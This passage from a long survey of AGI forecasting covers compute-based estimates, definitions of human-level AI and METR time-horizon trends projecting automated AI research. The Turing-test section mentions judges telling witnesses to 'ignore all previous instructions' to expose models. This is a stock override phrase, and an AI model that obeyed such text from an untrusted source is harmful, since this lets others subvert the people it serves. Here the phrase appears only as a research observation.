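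Epoch AI calls the slowdown perhaps the most subjective input. In the poll, the 15th percentile for the slowdown was about 10 and the 85th was 290. Raising it from the lower value to the higher one lowers the requirement from 10³⁶ to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Convergence Analysis tried other reasonable-seeming values for the slowdown and the length, and some of them moved the median a few decades later. The earliest median it could get was 2025, because the model assumes that transformative AI has not yet arrived.

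Researchers could in principle measure the slowdown. Barnett and Besiroglu propose showing volunteers a text one word at a time and asking them to stop when they are 90% sure whether a person wrote it. The volunteers would earn rewards for speed and for being right about as often as they claimed. The researchers would compare the volunteers' reading time with the ideal judge's, and could check whether the slowdown is constant across kinds of text.

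Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, roughly estimates the slowdown from an online game in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether the other party was human. Each side sent about 30 to 50 tokens, and the players guessed correctly 60% to 70% of the time. Liu calculates that they gathered 0.01 to 0.03 nats of evidence per token. An ideal judge would have gathered about 0.14 from GPT-4, so the slowdown is between 5 and 14. This is weak evidence, because the game used several models and the scaling law describes prediction of web text rather than conversation. Still, it suggests that people may be better judges than the poll assumed, which would make the requirement much higher.

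Assuming a slowdown of 10 and a paper of 4,000 words, Liu finds that a model would need two billion times GPT-4's compute. If GPT-4 cost $10 million, that much compute would cost about 200 years of world output. Liu concludes that the first AGI will not be a scaled-up version of GPT. The calculation holds algorithms and hardware prices fixed, so it estimates the cost of scaling up GPT-4's methods but is little help in predicting when AGI will arrive.

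Nuño Sempere reviewed the method for Epoch AI before publication. In *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023), he objects to a constant slowdown because judges who knew they were slow could correct for it by drawing stronger conclusions from what they saw. That is a good objection if judges give clues too little weight, but they can't correct for clues they never notice. He also suspects that people treat some evidence as support for the wrong conclusion. Such errors would slow a judge down on average, but would also make the judge confidently wrong more often, which the slowdown factor does not capture.

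Sempere also questioned the stopping rule. The formula assumes that the judge stops when close to 90% sure, but a model's text might be nearly perfect except for an occasional giveaway, like the malformed hands in some AI-generated pictures. The judge would then learn almost nothing for a long time and suddenly become far more than 90% sure. Sempere did not expect this to cause much error. He was more worried about whether scaling laws would continue to hold, and he described the result as a conditional forecast of an upper bound. He called the approach elegant and recommended publication.

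### Whether the floor is the entropy of text

The derivation treats E as the entropy of human text. Critics replied that E is only the loss that one type of network would approach when trained in one way on one dataset, and that a different architecture could approach a different loss. Barnett answered that E would equal the entropy for a sufficiently flexible type of model, but conceded that Hoffmann and colleagues' models would probably not reach the true entropy, partly because they could take in only a limited amount of preceding text. Scheibner and colleagues later found that the loss on web pages keeps falling as models see more context, which supports this concern.

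A small error in E matters a lot. If the true entropy were 0.05 nats below E, an ideal judge would gain at least 0.05 nats per token however large the model became. A human judge with a slowdown of 53 would then recognize the model after about 1,900 tokens, before the end of a paper. The worked example requires an excess loss of 0.017 nats, so E must be within 0.017 nats of the true entropy.

Existing estimates of E are less precise than that. Besiroglu, Barnett and two colleagues checked the Chinchilla scaling law by reconstructing 240 data points from the positions and colors of dots in a published chart. Their fit raised E from 1.69 to 1.82 nats, a change more than seven times the target excess loss. The standard error of their estimate, 0.03, is also larger than the target. In the original work, Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the published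 exponents made the fit worse.

The new constants reduce the compute requirement by a factor of about 120, to 1.7 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Convergence Analysis put them into a version of Epoch AI's program and got earlier dates. But the main lesson may be that the extrapolation goes far beyond the data. The largest models used to fit the scaling law have a little over 16 billion parameters, and the model in the worked example is about 5,000 times larger. Two curves can fit the same small models fairly well and still give compute estimates for a model that size that differ by a factor of a hundred.

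With the original constants, training would also require more than 2,000 times as much text as the developers of Llama 3 used. With the new ones, it would still require about 30 to 40 times as much. An upper bound on compute is only useful if someone can find or produce the data needed for training.

### From web text to science

Hoffmann and colleagues trained their models on text from the internet, and Epoch AI acknowledges that scientific writing may follow a different scaling law. Science is a small part of web text, so a model's average loss could keep falling because the model gets better at everything else. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe how the loss averaged over all tokens can fall smoothly while results on individual tasks improve, level off or get worse.

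In 2020 Lukas Finnveden extrapolated language models' benchmark scores from their loss. This bases the forecast on tasks instead of a judge's reading time, though someone still has to decide which scores count as human level. It also requires two predictions, first of the loss and then of the score. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found that they could predict benchmark accuracy better directly from the training budget, because errors compound over the two steps. Their result covers several popular benchmarks and does not show that a similar formula would work for research.

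A model that can write sound, non-fraudulent papers has presumably mastered the reasoning behind them, but that may not show it can do research. Critics pointed out that scientists also run experiments, and that important papers go beyond what earlier papers contain. A model could imitate the existing literature perfectly without discovering anything. Sempere raised a similar point when he asked whether texts with new discoveries fit the assumption that language is ergodic. Barnett agreed that research involves more than writing. He said he was mainly trying to predict when models could reason reliably over long stretches of text, and that economic or scientific effects might come later.

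### Brain-based estimates and the growth of compute

The best-known earlier forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, usually called Bio Anchors. It also compares a compute requirement with growing effective compute, but bases the requirement on biology. One anchor combines the computation of a human brain with assumptions about the length of the tasks the AI must learn. Another is the computation of all animal brains over evolution, about 10⁴⁵ FLOP. Barnett and Besiroglu object that the resulting requirements span over 20 orders of magnitude and that such a model makes no testable predictions about intermediate progress. Their own distribution is also very wide, but an experiment on human judges could narrow it, while no comparable experiment would show which biological anchor is right.

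Cotra's median for AGI was in the 2050s. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), that was too late mainly because she underestimated algorithmic progress. She put it at about 30% a year, based on research on image classifiers, but it was actually about 200%. Effective compute therefore grew by a factor of 10.7 a year, not the 3.6 she had expected. When a later analyst put the measured growth into a 2023 successor to Cotra's model, the estimate for AGI moved to 2030. So an error in one growth rate can matter more than careful work on the compute requirement. Epoch AI also based its estimate of algorithmic progress on computer vision, but used a faster rate of 2.5 times a year.

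Liu puts GPT-4's training at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If growth has continued at the rates that Astral Codex Ten reports, the largest runs now use about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, three and a half years after GPT-4's release in March 2023. Algorithms would also have improved, so matching such a run with the methods of GPT-4's time would take about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. These are extrapolations, and companies' actual runs may differ.

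On these figures, effective compute is about 1/250 of the 2 × 10³¹ FLOP in the worked example and would reach it in about two and a half years. Under the refitted constants, effective compute is about half of the requirement and would meet it within months. With the original constants and the poll's median length of 21,000 tokens, meeting the requirement would take about six more years. These estimates all use a slowdown of 53. With Liu's slowdown of about 10, the wait for even a single paper would be about seven years.

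### What reinforcement learning changes

The Direct Approach assumes that developers make models more capable by training them to imitate human text more closely. But reinforcement learning can reward answers that no person would have written. A model trained this way may solve problems that defeat most experts and still write in a style that readers recognize within a page. It would then fail the judge's test for reasons unrelated to competence, as a very strong Go program would.

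The upper bound still holds in principle. If a certain amount of compute would be enough for a model to imitate scientists convincingly, a better method can only lower the amount needed for competence. But the bound may now be so far above the true requirement that it is little help in predicting the date. Epoch AI lowered its compute requirements to allow for the possibility of a more efficient way to automate reasoning, but it had no means of estimating how much more efficient that might be.

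Reinforcement learning also makes compute harder to compare. It does not reduce the excess loss on human text and may increase it, so adding its compute to pre-training compute overstates how close a model is to passing the judge's test. But pre-training compute alone understates what the model can do. How much this matters probably depends on the kind of work. Reinforcement learning is easiest to apply where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and much of coding. Models may still depend mostly on what they learned by imitating people when they choose a research question or judge whether a result is interesting, so an imitation-based bound could remain informative for those skills.

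## What "human-level" is taken to mean

People who call an AI system human-level usually have one of four tests in mind: predicting text as well as people do, passing for a person in conversation, matching people on examinations and puzzles, or doing a person's job. Forecasts based on a test of imitation may have quite different dates from those based on a test of competence, because a model can outdo experts and still be easy to recognize as a machine.

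As of late 2026, models predict the next token better than people and can pass for people in short chats. They outscore most people on many exams, and a set of puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for machines stayed hard for only about half a year. There is no comparable evidence that a model can do a whole job.

### Passing for a person in conversation

In 1950 the computer scientist Alan Turing proposed a game in which a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine. The machine passes if the judge can't reliably tell which is which. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran this game with 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online. Each judge chatted with a person and an AI system on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose the one that seemed human. The researchers analyzed 1,023 games, with a median of 8 messages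 in 4.2 minutes.

They tested some models with only a short instruction to seem human, and others with a persona as well. The persona was an introverted 19-year-old who likes internet culture, uses slang and mostly answers in fewer than five words. They also included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that the judges could recognize a weak opponent.

| System | Share of games in which the judge chose it as the human |
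|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% |

Guessing would give 50%. With the persona, GPT-4.5 did significantly better than the people it competed against, and LLaMa did about as well as them. Both models passed the Turing test under its usual rules, which include Turing's suggested five minutes.

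The judges' methods make this weaker evidence of intelligence. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most accurate when they wrote something strange or tried a trick such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions, but few did. Ignorance was also a good sign that a witness was human, so a model had to avoid displaying some of its knowledge. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a system is, and that intelligence is only part of being humanlike.

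A long test with expert judges would be much harder to pass. One of the Metaculus questions described below requires a two-hour test in which the judges are told to ask difficult questions and try to expose the machine. A judge who gained 0.1 nats of evidence in five minutes would do little better than guess. At the same rate, a two-hour test, which is 24 times as long, would give 2.4 nats, more than the 1.76 that the Direct Approach's judge needs on average to become 90% confident.

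The idea that more time would help judges spot the model assumes that they read the evidence correctly but slowly. In five-minute tests, judges chose GPT-4.5 over a real person 73% of the time, so they were drawing the wrong conclusion from what they saw, and more time would not necessarily correct that. Experts might do better because they know which questions expose a model. Jones and Bergen found no consistent advantage for participants who knew more about language models, but they did not specifically recruit experts, and they left longer tests to future work. Their result therefore doesn't show whether a model would pass a longer test with expert judges.

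### Examinations and puzzles

The best models now outscore most people on written examinations, and in some subjects they outscore most specialists. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) collects results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. They include 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 57.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from many fields.

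We can infer less from a model's high test score than from a person's. Human abilities tend to go together, so someone who can solve research problems in mathematics can almost certainly also remember last week's meeting. A model may have the first ability without the second, and it may have seen questions like those on the test in training.

The ARC Prize Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 to avoid the second problem. It consists of unfamiliar games without instructions, in which a player must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. About 500 members of the public played the games to provide a human baseline, and the foundation reports that people can solve all of them. In April 2026, when the benchmark was new, its co-creator François Chollet said the top models scored below 1%, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. He added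 that any rapid improvement would be real progress toward AGI.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for Astra, 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the program that connects the model to the games. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. With the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one step to the next and compresses long histories so that it can keep using them.

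Both scores are informative. People remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the Provider Adapter is arguably closer to how a person plays. But the Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. The most widely shared comparison was between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7% on that harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown in July how much the harness matters. Sol solved all six levels of one game once it could retain its reasoning, while no model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

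With the Provider Adapter, Astra also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The median covers only people who completed the level, so it is not an especially easy standard. ARC Prize had expected people to need fewer actions because it thought a machine might solve a game but only with far more trial and error.

Even so, the foundation writes that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the real world often has neither. When ARC Prize launched the benchmark, it also said that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. Models have thus passed this test for puzzles of a certain kind, though the best result depends on the Provider Adapter.

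### Doing a person's job

The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI sets this test, with strong professionals as the standard. The closest available evidence comes from benchmarks of work-like tasks. According to AGI Society, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (which tests the use of ordinary computer programs), 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

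These percentages are hard to convert into a share of a job. The tasks may be harder than a typical day's work, and a score of 60% has no clear meaning without scores for human workers on the same tasks. But someone has already chosen each task, described it and decided what counts as success. That is a large part of the work in most jobs, so even a score of 100% would leave some of the job untested.

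Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, proposed ten substantially different tasks and said that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. This is sensible because preparing a model for ten unlike tasks is harder than preparing it for one benchmark. But the proposal still tests a set of achievements, and a system could pass without being able to replace any particular employee.

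### Metaculus's two questions

Two Metaculus questions combine several of these tests. The easier one, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, originally used the term AGI and is now about "weakly general AI". The harder one is about the first "general AI". In both, a single system must meet all four criteria and be integrated enough to, for example, explain its reasoning on one of the tasks.

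| | "Weakly general AI" (early wording) | "General AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots | Reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio files |
| Language or knowledge | At least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge | At least 90% mean accuracy on a question-and-answer dataset covering many fields |
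| Problem solving | 75th percentile on the full mathematics section of the SAT, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | At least 90% on interview-level problems from the APPS programming benchmark, counting one answer per problem |
| Games or physical skill | Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or an equivalent, from written instructions, given suitable robotic equipment |
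| Who can do it | A typical college-educated person, easily | At least some people |

(A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big".)

Copies of the harder question differ in the accuracy they require on the question-and-answer dataset. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction market that mirrors the question, requires a 90% average and at least 75% on every task. A copy of the Metaculus page from March 2026, in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, requires only the 90% average.

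For the easier question, Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, claimed in February 2026 that models had met every requirement except the Atari item. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT. The question requires a single model to pass them all, but this is probably a small problem, since newer models tend to be better at all three. The Turing test is a more serious problem, because Metaculus's administrators have interpreted the Loebner standard as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, and Jones and Bergen used ordinary people. On that interpretation, the Turing test and the Atari game both remain open, and the Atari game has nothing to do with language.

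The two-hour Turing test and the model car are the main obstacles in the harder question. The question-and-answer and programming items are unlikely to delay the date for long, given what models can now do in mathematics, although a minimum score on every task is harder to reach than an average. Conversation is partly a language problem, but the car is a robotics problem. A model could write perfect assembly instructions and still be unable to fit the parts together.

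The rules for settling the harder question make its date less exact than the criteria suggest. The question can be settled by a public demonstration, a "confident credible statement" by a developer that its system could meet the criteria, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts. A single demonstration is enough for the conversation item and for the car, so the date is not necessarily when a system could do these things every day.

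### Definitions of AGI

Company leaders have recently said that AGI has arrived, but they have not always said what they mean by it. After Astra's release, Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, said "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he thought "we're there". AGI Society notes that neither gave a definition or a test. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that earlier in 2026 Huang had accepted a modest standard, an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

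Researchers at Google DeepMind distinguish between the breadth of a system's abilities and its level of performance, which are combined in a single threshold. A chess program plays at a very high level but can do almost nothing else, while a chatbot may have a wide range of abilities but perform only moderately well in many of them. The distinction makes it clearer what two people disagree about, but they still have to choose which combination of breadth and performance counts as AGI.

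*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard for both. It takes ten broad abilities from a widely used theory of human intelligence, which psychologists derived from how people's results on many different tests vary together. Each ability counts for a tenth of the total score, and a score of 100% means AGI.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
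|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The separate scores are more useful than the total. GPT-5 got full marks for language and mathematics but zero for storing new memories. The memory storage score did not change in about two and a half years, so its past trend can't be used to predict when it will reach full marks. A forecaster who looked only at the total, which rose 30 points in the same period, might expect 100% in early 2029. The choice to weight the scores equally also means that a system with no lasting memory could score 90%, although it might be useless for any job that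 takes more than a day to learn.

Hendrycks and colleagues say their score does not directly predict automation, because it measures general mental abilities and leaves out specialized skills that employers pay for. A model could score 100% without meeting the Forecasting Research Institute's standard, since a well-educated adult is not a top professional in every field.

A February 2026 comment in *Nature* uses a much more lenient standard. In it, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen (not the Bergen of the Turing test experiment) and David Danks argue that current language models already have general intelligence. As Erika Johnson reports for their university, they sort the evidence into three tiers. Models reach the Turing-test tier with basic literacy and adequate conversation. They reach the expert tier with gold-medal results in academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving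 in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third tier, superhuman, includes revolutionary scientific discoveries, which Chen and colleagues don't require because few people make them.

Their main argument is that we should judge models by the same standard as people. No individual knows everything, and people have false memories and biases, yet we still regard them as generally intelligent, so errors and gaps in a model's knowledge should not disqualify it either. This is persuasive against anyone who demands perfection, but less so against someone who points to an ability that nearly every person has and a model lacks, such as remembering what happened yesterday.

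*Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the comment moves from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if they were the same. The difference matters for forecasts because someone could agree that models have a general kind of intelligence and still deny that they can do nearly all intellectual work, which is what AGI means in most forecasts about the economy or research. Other critics say that judging people and models only by their outputs treats both as comparable black boxes, even though engineers designed the models and know their operating principles. Leon Bergen thinks that knowing how to build a model is different from understanding why it works, and that nobody yet has a detailed account of how its abilities emerged.

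### Abilities the tests leave out

Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether a model can learn on the job, the way a new employee makes far fewer mistakes in the tenth week than in the first. Epoch AI tested this in *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) by having models play *Earthborne Rangers*, a long and fairly obscure card-based game, 10 or 30 times in a row. The models had the rulebook, could take notes, and knew that only the last fifth of the games would count.

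The models' scores barely changed. An expert player reaches about 20 of the 21 objectives, and all the models stayed far below that throughout. Players build a deck of cards before each game, and the choice of deck can double the achievable score, but the models experimented little and mostly reused the same few types. A written strategy guide raised their scores by only 2 to 3.5 objectives, although Epoch AI later got a larger effect with a more specific guide.

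This seems to conflict with ARC-AGI-3, where Astra learned new games in fewer actions than people. This may be because an ARC-AGI-3 game is small enough for a model to work out its rules completely, while *Earthborne Rangers* takes two to four hours and rewards judgment built up over many games. Astra may also be better at learning than GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the models in Epoch AI's main comparison, which was published in July, before Astra's release. The expert score comes from a single experienced player. The result is good evidence about the models tested, but it does not show a lasting limit.

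A related objection is that models learn less efficiently than people, since they train on far more text than any child encounters. ARC Prize's definition of AGI requires a system to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, but ARC-AGI-3 counts only the actions a model takes in the game, not its training. Chen and colleagues reply that efficiency is not part of intelligence. Data efficiency still matters for forecasting, because a model that needs enormous amounts of data can do work for which the data exist but may do badly in a new field with few examples.

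Critics also point to reliability. The comparison with human error is fair for judging whether a system is intelligent at all, but an employer needs to know how often the system fails, whether it detects its own failures, and how much it costs to check its work. A model that does excellent work nine times out of ten may still need a person to review everything it does, in which case it has not replaced that person.

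The definitions differ most on whether they require physical skill. Metaculus requires it for general AI. Hendrycks and colleagues leave it out because they want to measure the mind and not its "actuators or sensors". Chen and colleagues mention the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech and was no less intelligent for it. His example is a good reason to leave physical skill out of a definition of intelligence, but such a definition does not help someone who wants to know when machines could run a laboratory or a factory.

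### How the choice of tests changes the interval

The tests differ so much that a forecaster can get almost any interval by choosing which ones mark its start and end. The table below changes only the definitions, not the technology. It uses February 2026, when Chen and colleagues' comment appeared, as the AGI date under a lenient definition, and 2050, the median answer in the Forecasting Research Institute's expert survey, as the date under a demanding one.

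| Test for a human-level language model | Interval to AGI, lenient definition | Interval to AGI, demanding definition |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts the next token better than people (by 2019) | At most 7 years | About 31 years |
| Passes a five-minute Turing test (March 2025) | Less than a year | About 25 years |
| Passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test (not yet shown) | Negative: AGI came first | Less than 24 years, if passed before 2050 |

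In the first two rows the starting date is already known, so subtracting it from the median date for AGI gives the median interval, still subject to the survey's condition on the 2050 date. The difference between less than a year and 31 years therefore comes almost entirely from differences in definition. The negative interval makes sense if AGI requires only broad competence while a human-level language model has to fool experts for two hours.

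Comparing the dates of Metaculus's two questions raises a similar problem, because part of the gap between them is the time it takes to build a robot that can assemble a model car. Progress in language models might help with that, but slow progress in robotics would widen the gap even if language models improved exactly as expected.

The most useful starting point for the argument that AI could speed up its own development is a model that can do a substantial part of machine learning research. None of the four tests measures this directly. Examinations cover some of the knowledge involved. The job test would include research, but a model might be able to automate much of AI research years before it could do every other office job. A model might also pass for a teenager in a five-minute chat without being able to help with research.

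## Dating automated research from the length of tasks models complete

Forecasters studying the time from human-level language models to general AI have shifted their attention from the quality of a model's text to the work it can finish, especially machine learning research. According to *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, some economic models predict that if AI agents automated this research, many years of progress at the current rate could take months.

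Many of these forecasts start from the time horizon, a measure the nonprofit METR introduced in March 2025. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. A model with a 50% horizon of one hour succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The time horizon reflects how hard the tasks are for people, and the model may finish them in minutes.

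### How METR measures a time horizon

For its first study, METR tested 13 models from 2019 to 2025 on 170 tasks in programming, cybersecurity and machine learning, according to Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025). No existing test was both easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for the latest models, so METR combined three sets of tasks. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes the easiest set as 66 single-step software tasks that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, and the hardest, RE-Bench, as problems on which most experts can make some progress in eight hours.

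METR timed skilled people on the tasks and recorded how often each model succeeded. As Witkin explains in *Against the METR graph*, it then fitted a logistic curve to the model's success rates and found the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. One way to write such a curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and s sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If s is 1, each doubling of the task length halves the odds of success. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would then succeed at 33% of 32-hour tasks, 67% of 8-hour tasks and 80% of 4-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon would be 4 hours. METR's results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview were close to this, with at least 16 hours at 50% and about 4 hours at 80%. A flatter curve puts the two horizons further apart. If s is 0.66, the 80% horizon is only about an eighth of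 the 50% horizon.

### The trend and its doubling time

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 59 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (evaluation) | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a work week |

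Most of the values up to Claude Opus 4.6 come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The last value comes from METR's update of November 20, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR added much longer tasks for that update, so the last row is not strictly comparable with the others. The work-week figure is second-hand, from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the news site The Information.

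METR's first study found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has been faster since 2024. *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates that the horizon now grows about 10 times a year, doubling every 3.6 months, compared with about 3 times a year before. Faisal also gives a doubling time of 3.6 months for the November update.

These rates are less certain than they look because they depend on measurements that METR's David Rein, quoted by Lee, calls "extremely noisy." METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. If the horizon was 12 hours, the doubling time over the 14 months from o1 to Opus 4.6 was 3.4 months, but the ends of the interval give 4.7 and 2.1 months.

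People who extended the older trend have been too cautious. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the Bio Anchors report and now works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By March, she considered her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative, as she explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is already about 40 hours, with months of the year left.

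The fast growth may not last. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of compute spending and companies can no longer increase that share so quickly. The November update shows no slowdown yet, but Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that the acceleration may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check.

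### What the tasks leave out

The original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Few were very long, and METR had often estimated the human time for these instead of measuring it. A model that solves nearly every task in such a set could have a horizon of 20 hours or 60. The people METR timed also differed in skill. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project believes more skilled people tended to do the longer tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are for an ordinary professional.

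Real work is also messier than METR's tasks. METR points out that a program can score all of them, that none involves working with or against other agents, and that few require careful use of a scarce resource. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. This seems too strong for the coding part of AI research, since programmers also check their work by running tests. The criticism is fairer for the parts of research that require deciding what is worth studying.

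METR's November update tested this kind of judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of the tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Designing evaluations is part of METR's own research, so the first result is probably better evidence about automated research than another doubling in the length of coding tasks models complete would be.

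### From a work week to a work year

Suppose a model could do machine learning research by itself once its horizon reached 2,000 hours, about a working year. Going from 16 hours to 2,000 takes about 7 doublings, or 28 months at 4 months per doubling. Starting from March 2026, when METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview, the horizon would reach 2,000 hours in July 2028.

The table shows how this date changes with the doubling time and the success rate. An 80% horizon of 4 hours needs two more doublings to reach the same length.

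| Doubling time | 2,000 hours at 50% success | 2,000 hours at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | December 2027 | June 2028 |
| 4 months | July 2028 | March 2029 |
| 7 months | April 2030 | June 2031 |

The newest measurement fits the middle row. At 4 months per doubling, a task length of 16 hours in March grows to 45 hours in September, close to the work week reported for GPT-6 Astra. Starting from 40 hours in September 2026, with a doubling time of 3.6 months, gives a projected date of May 2028. OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

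In a 2025 study, METR projected that the length of tasks models complete would reach one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. If that length doubled every 4 months from 16 hours, it would reach 167 hours in the spring of 2027.

The forecast date depends as much on the target horizon as on the growth rate. If horizons double every 4 months, the date would be 14 months earlier if research required a one-month horizon rather than a one-year horizon. Nobody knows which horizon on METR's tasks corresponds to doing research unaided, or whether any does. Second Thoughts made a similar point when people took the 2025 study to mean that AGI was five years away.

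### From coding to research taste

The AI Futures Project starts from the same trend but also accounts for AI's effect on its own development. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) follows one leading company through three stages.

The first stage ends with an automated coder, AI so good at coding that the company would rather lose its human software engineers than the AI. In the original version, the forecaster guesses what time horizon this requires and extrapolates METR's trend to find how much effective compute that horizon would take. The program then estimates when the company will have that much compute. It allows for slower growth in chips, money and staff, which would delay the date, and for help from AI, which would bring it forward.

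The second stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher, an AI that the company would rather have working alone than the best human team working without AI. To reach this level, the AI also needs research taste, meaning skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Automated coding speeds up the second stage, but the need for computers to run the experiments limits the speedup. The length of the stage also depends on how good the AI's research taste is when coding becomes automatic, and how fast that taste improves.

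In the third stage, AI does all the research on AI software, and the group tracks two general milestones. The first, top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks, and is the closest of the group's milestones to AGI. The second, superintelligence, must exceed the best people by twice as much as they exceed the median professional.

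The third stage might take months or many years. In the December 2025 version with median settings, if only research taste improved, each doubling of the research speed-up would take 20% longer than the last. In 38% of the simulations the doublings got faster instead. Eli Lifland, one of the model's creators, estimated a 30% chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence in under a year, and a 60% chance in under three years. His estimates account for automation of chip production and the wider economy, which the model leaves out.

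The date of the automated coder depends heavily on the shape of METR's trend. The group argues that an AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of any length, so the horizon must at some point become infinite. Steady doubling would never achieve this, so successive doublings should get faster. If the first takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, 7 doublings take 21 months instead of 28, and the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. If each takes 10% more time, 7 doublings take 38 months. So far the data are too noisy to distinguish between these patterns.

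Thomas Kwa of METR found that changing the parameter for this effect alone could move the forecast date of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. With steady doubling and Kokotajlo's other settings from December 2025, the date was 2034, five years later than Kokotajlo's main forecast. Also assuming a doubling time of about 4 months brought the date back to 2030.

### A simpler model without time horizons

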